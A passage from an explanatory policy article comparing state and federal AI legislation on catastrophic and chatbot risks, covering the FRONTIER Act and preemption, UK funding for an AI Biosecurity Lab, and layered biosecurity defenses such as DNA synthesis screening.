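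A Utah bill, HB 286, would have covered both risks. It would have required large developers to publish a public safety plan and, for chatbots that had at least a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access, a child protection plan. The White House called the bill "unfixable" in a letter to the state senate's majority leader, and it failed in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

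### Congress after the November 2026 elections

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without a vote in Congress. An executive order in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that federal rules override some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. A House draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would have blocked state laws for three years.

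The leading bill is now the FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would also let the secretary of commerce suspend the development or use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The three state laws give no official a comparable power.

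As introduced, the bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. States could keep their protections for minors and their rules for companies that deploy AI. This would leave catastrophic risk mostly to the federal government and children's safety mostly to the states. Protection for adults in crisis would be less certain, because the exception for minors wouldn't cover them. To keep protecting them, a law such as SB 243 would have to count as a rule about deploying chatbots, even though companies such as OpenAI both develop and deploy them.

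Democrats then won both houses of Congress and will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trahan is rewriting the bill so that it overrides only state laws weaker than the federal one, but Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. Democrats will still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. The FRONTIER Act's approach to catastrophic risk has support in both parties, but the dispute over state laws could still keep it from passing.

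At a December debate reported by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Fiefia argued that states should handle children's online safety and the federal government should handle catastrophes that cross state lines. This division makes sense for epidemics, which no state can contain alone. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, replied that companies operating nationwide face conflicting state rules, such as laws that require them to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they may keep. His objection is reasonable for age checks but less persuasive for crisis protocols, since a company can follow the strictest state's protocol everywhere.

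### Government testing and public money

Under SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, developers have to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, and apparently could comply by disclosing that none were. State officials don't test models under any of the three. Governments do test models through specialist bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act, a proposal in Congress, would create a formal process for testing and verifying models, led by the US institute.

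In October 2026 the British government announced an AI spending package that included another 120 million for the AI Security Institute and 65 million for countermeasures against pathogens. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) gives these amounts in euros, but they are probably in pounds, because the article also gives the new lab's funding in euros, while the government gives that figure in pounds.

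That lab is the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money. The government's announcement, republished by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, says the lab will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more in kind, through computing, credits for using their models, privileged access and technical support. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* reports that Google DeepMind will collaborate on research.

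A lab that relies on AI companies for its tools may find it awkward to criticize them. This matters less than it would for the AI Security Institute, because the lab's main job isn't to judge the companies' models. The lab's work would also be useful in a natural epidemic, so funding it could be worthwhile even if nobody ever uses AI to make a weapon.

None of the programs in Reid's article is specifically for chatbot users in distress, although the AI Security Institute could spend some of its money studying them. California assigned its Office of Suicide Prevention to collect companies' reports under SB 243, but the bill appropriated no money. By contrast, New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws on catastrophic risk.

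These examples don't allow a fair comparison of public spending on the two risks. Governments also pay for crisis lines, hospitals and mental-health clinics, which help people whether or not a chatbot made them worse, so much of the public spending on chatbot harms wouldn't appear in any AI budget.

### DNA screening and other layers of defense

Companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA check the customer's identity and whether the requested sequence could be dangerous. In the United States, a 2024 White House framework required federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that screened their orders. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. A law of the kind AI companies' leaders have requested could cover all buyers, including those without federal funding.

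Screening is part of a broader nine-measure strategy that RAND (2026) published in August. Lead author Steph Guerra says the strategy addresses three dangers: AI that makes weapons easier to acquire, AI that helps people get around controls on materials, and AI that helps design agents not found in nature. Screening is most useful against known threats, so early detection and fast vaccine development, the British lab's first two tasks, matter more when a threat is new.

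Several imperfect measures together can be much stronger than any one of them. If each of nine measures stopped 30% of attempts and they worked independently, only about 4% of attempts would get past them all. Real measures aren't independent, since a skilled attacker who gets past one is more likely to get past the next, so the true figure would probably be higher, perhaps much higher.

RAND designed its strategy for events at least ten times as bad as the Covid-19 pandemic, which caused about 7 million confirmed deaths. State laws define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. That lower threshold can be reasonable because the laws mainly require plans and reports, which cost a large company little. Only a greater danger would justify measures that burden every biology laboratory in a country, and the case for those measures depends much more on forecasts that nobody has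 been able to test.
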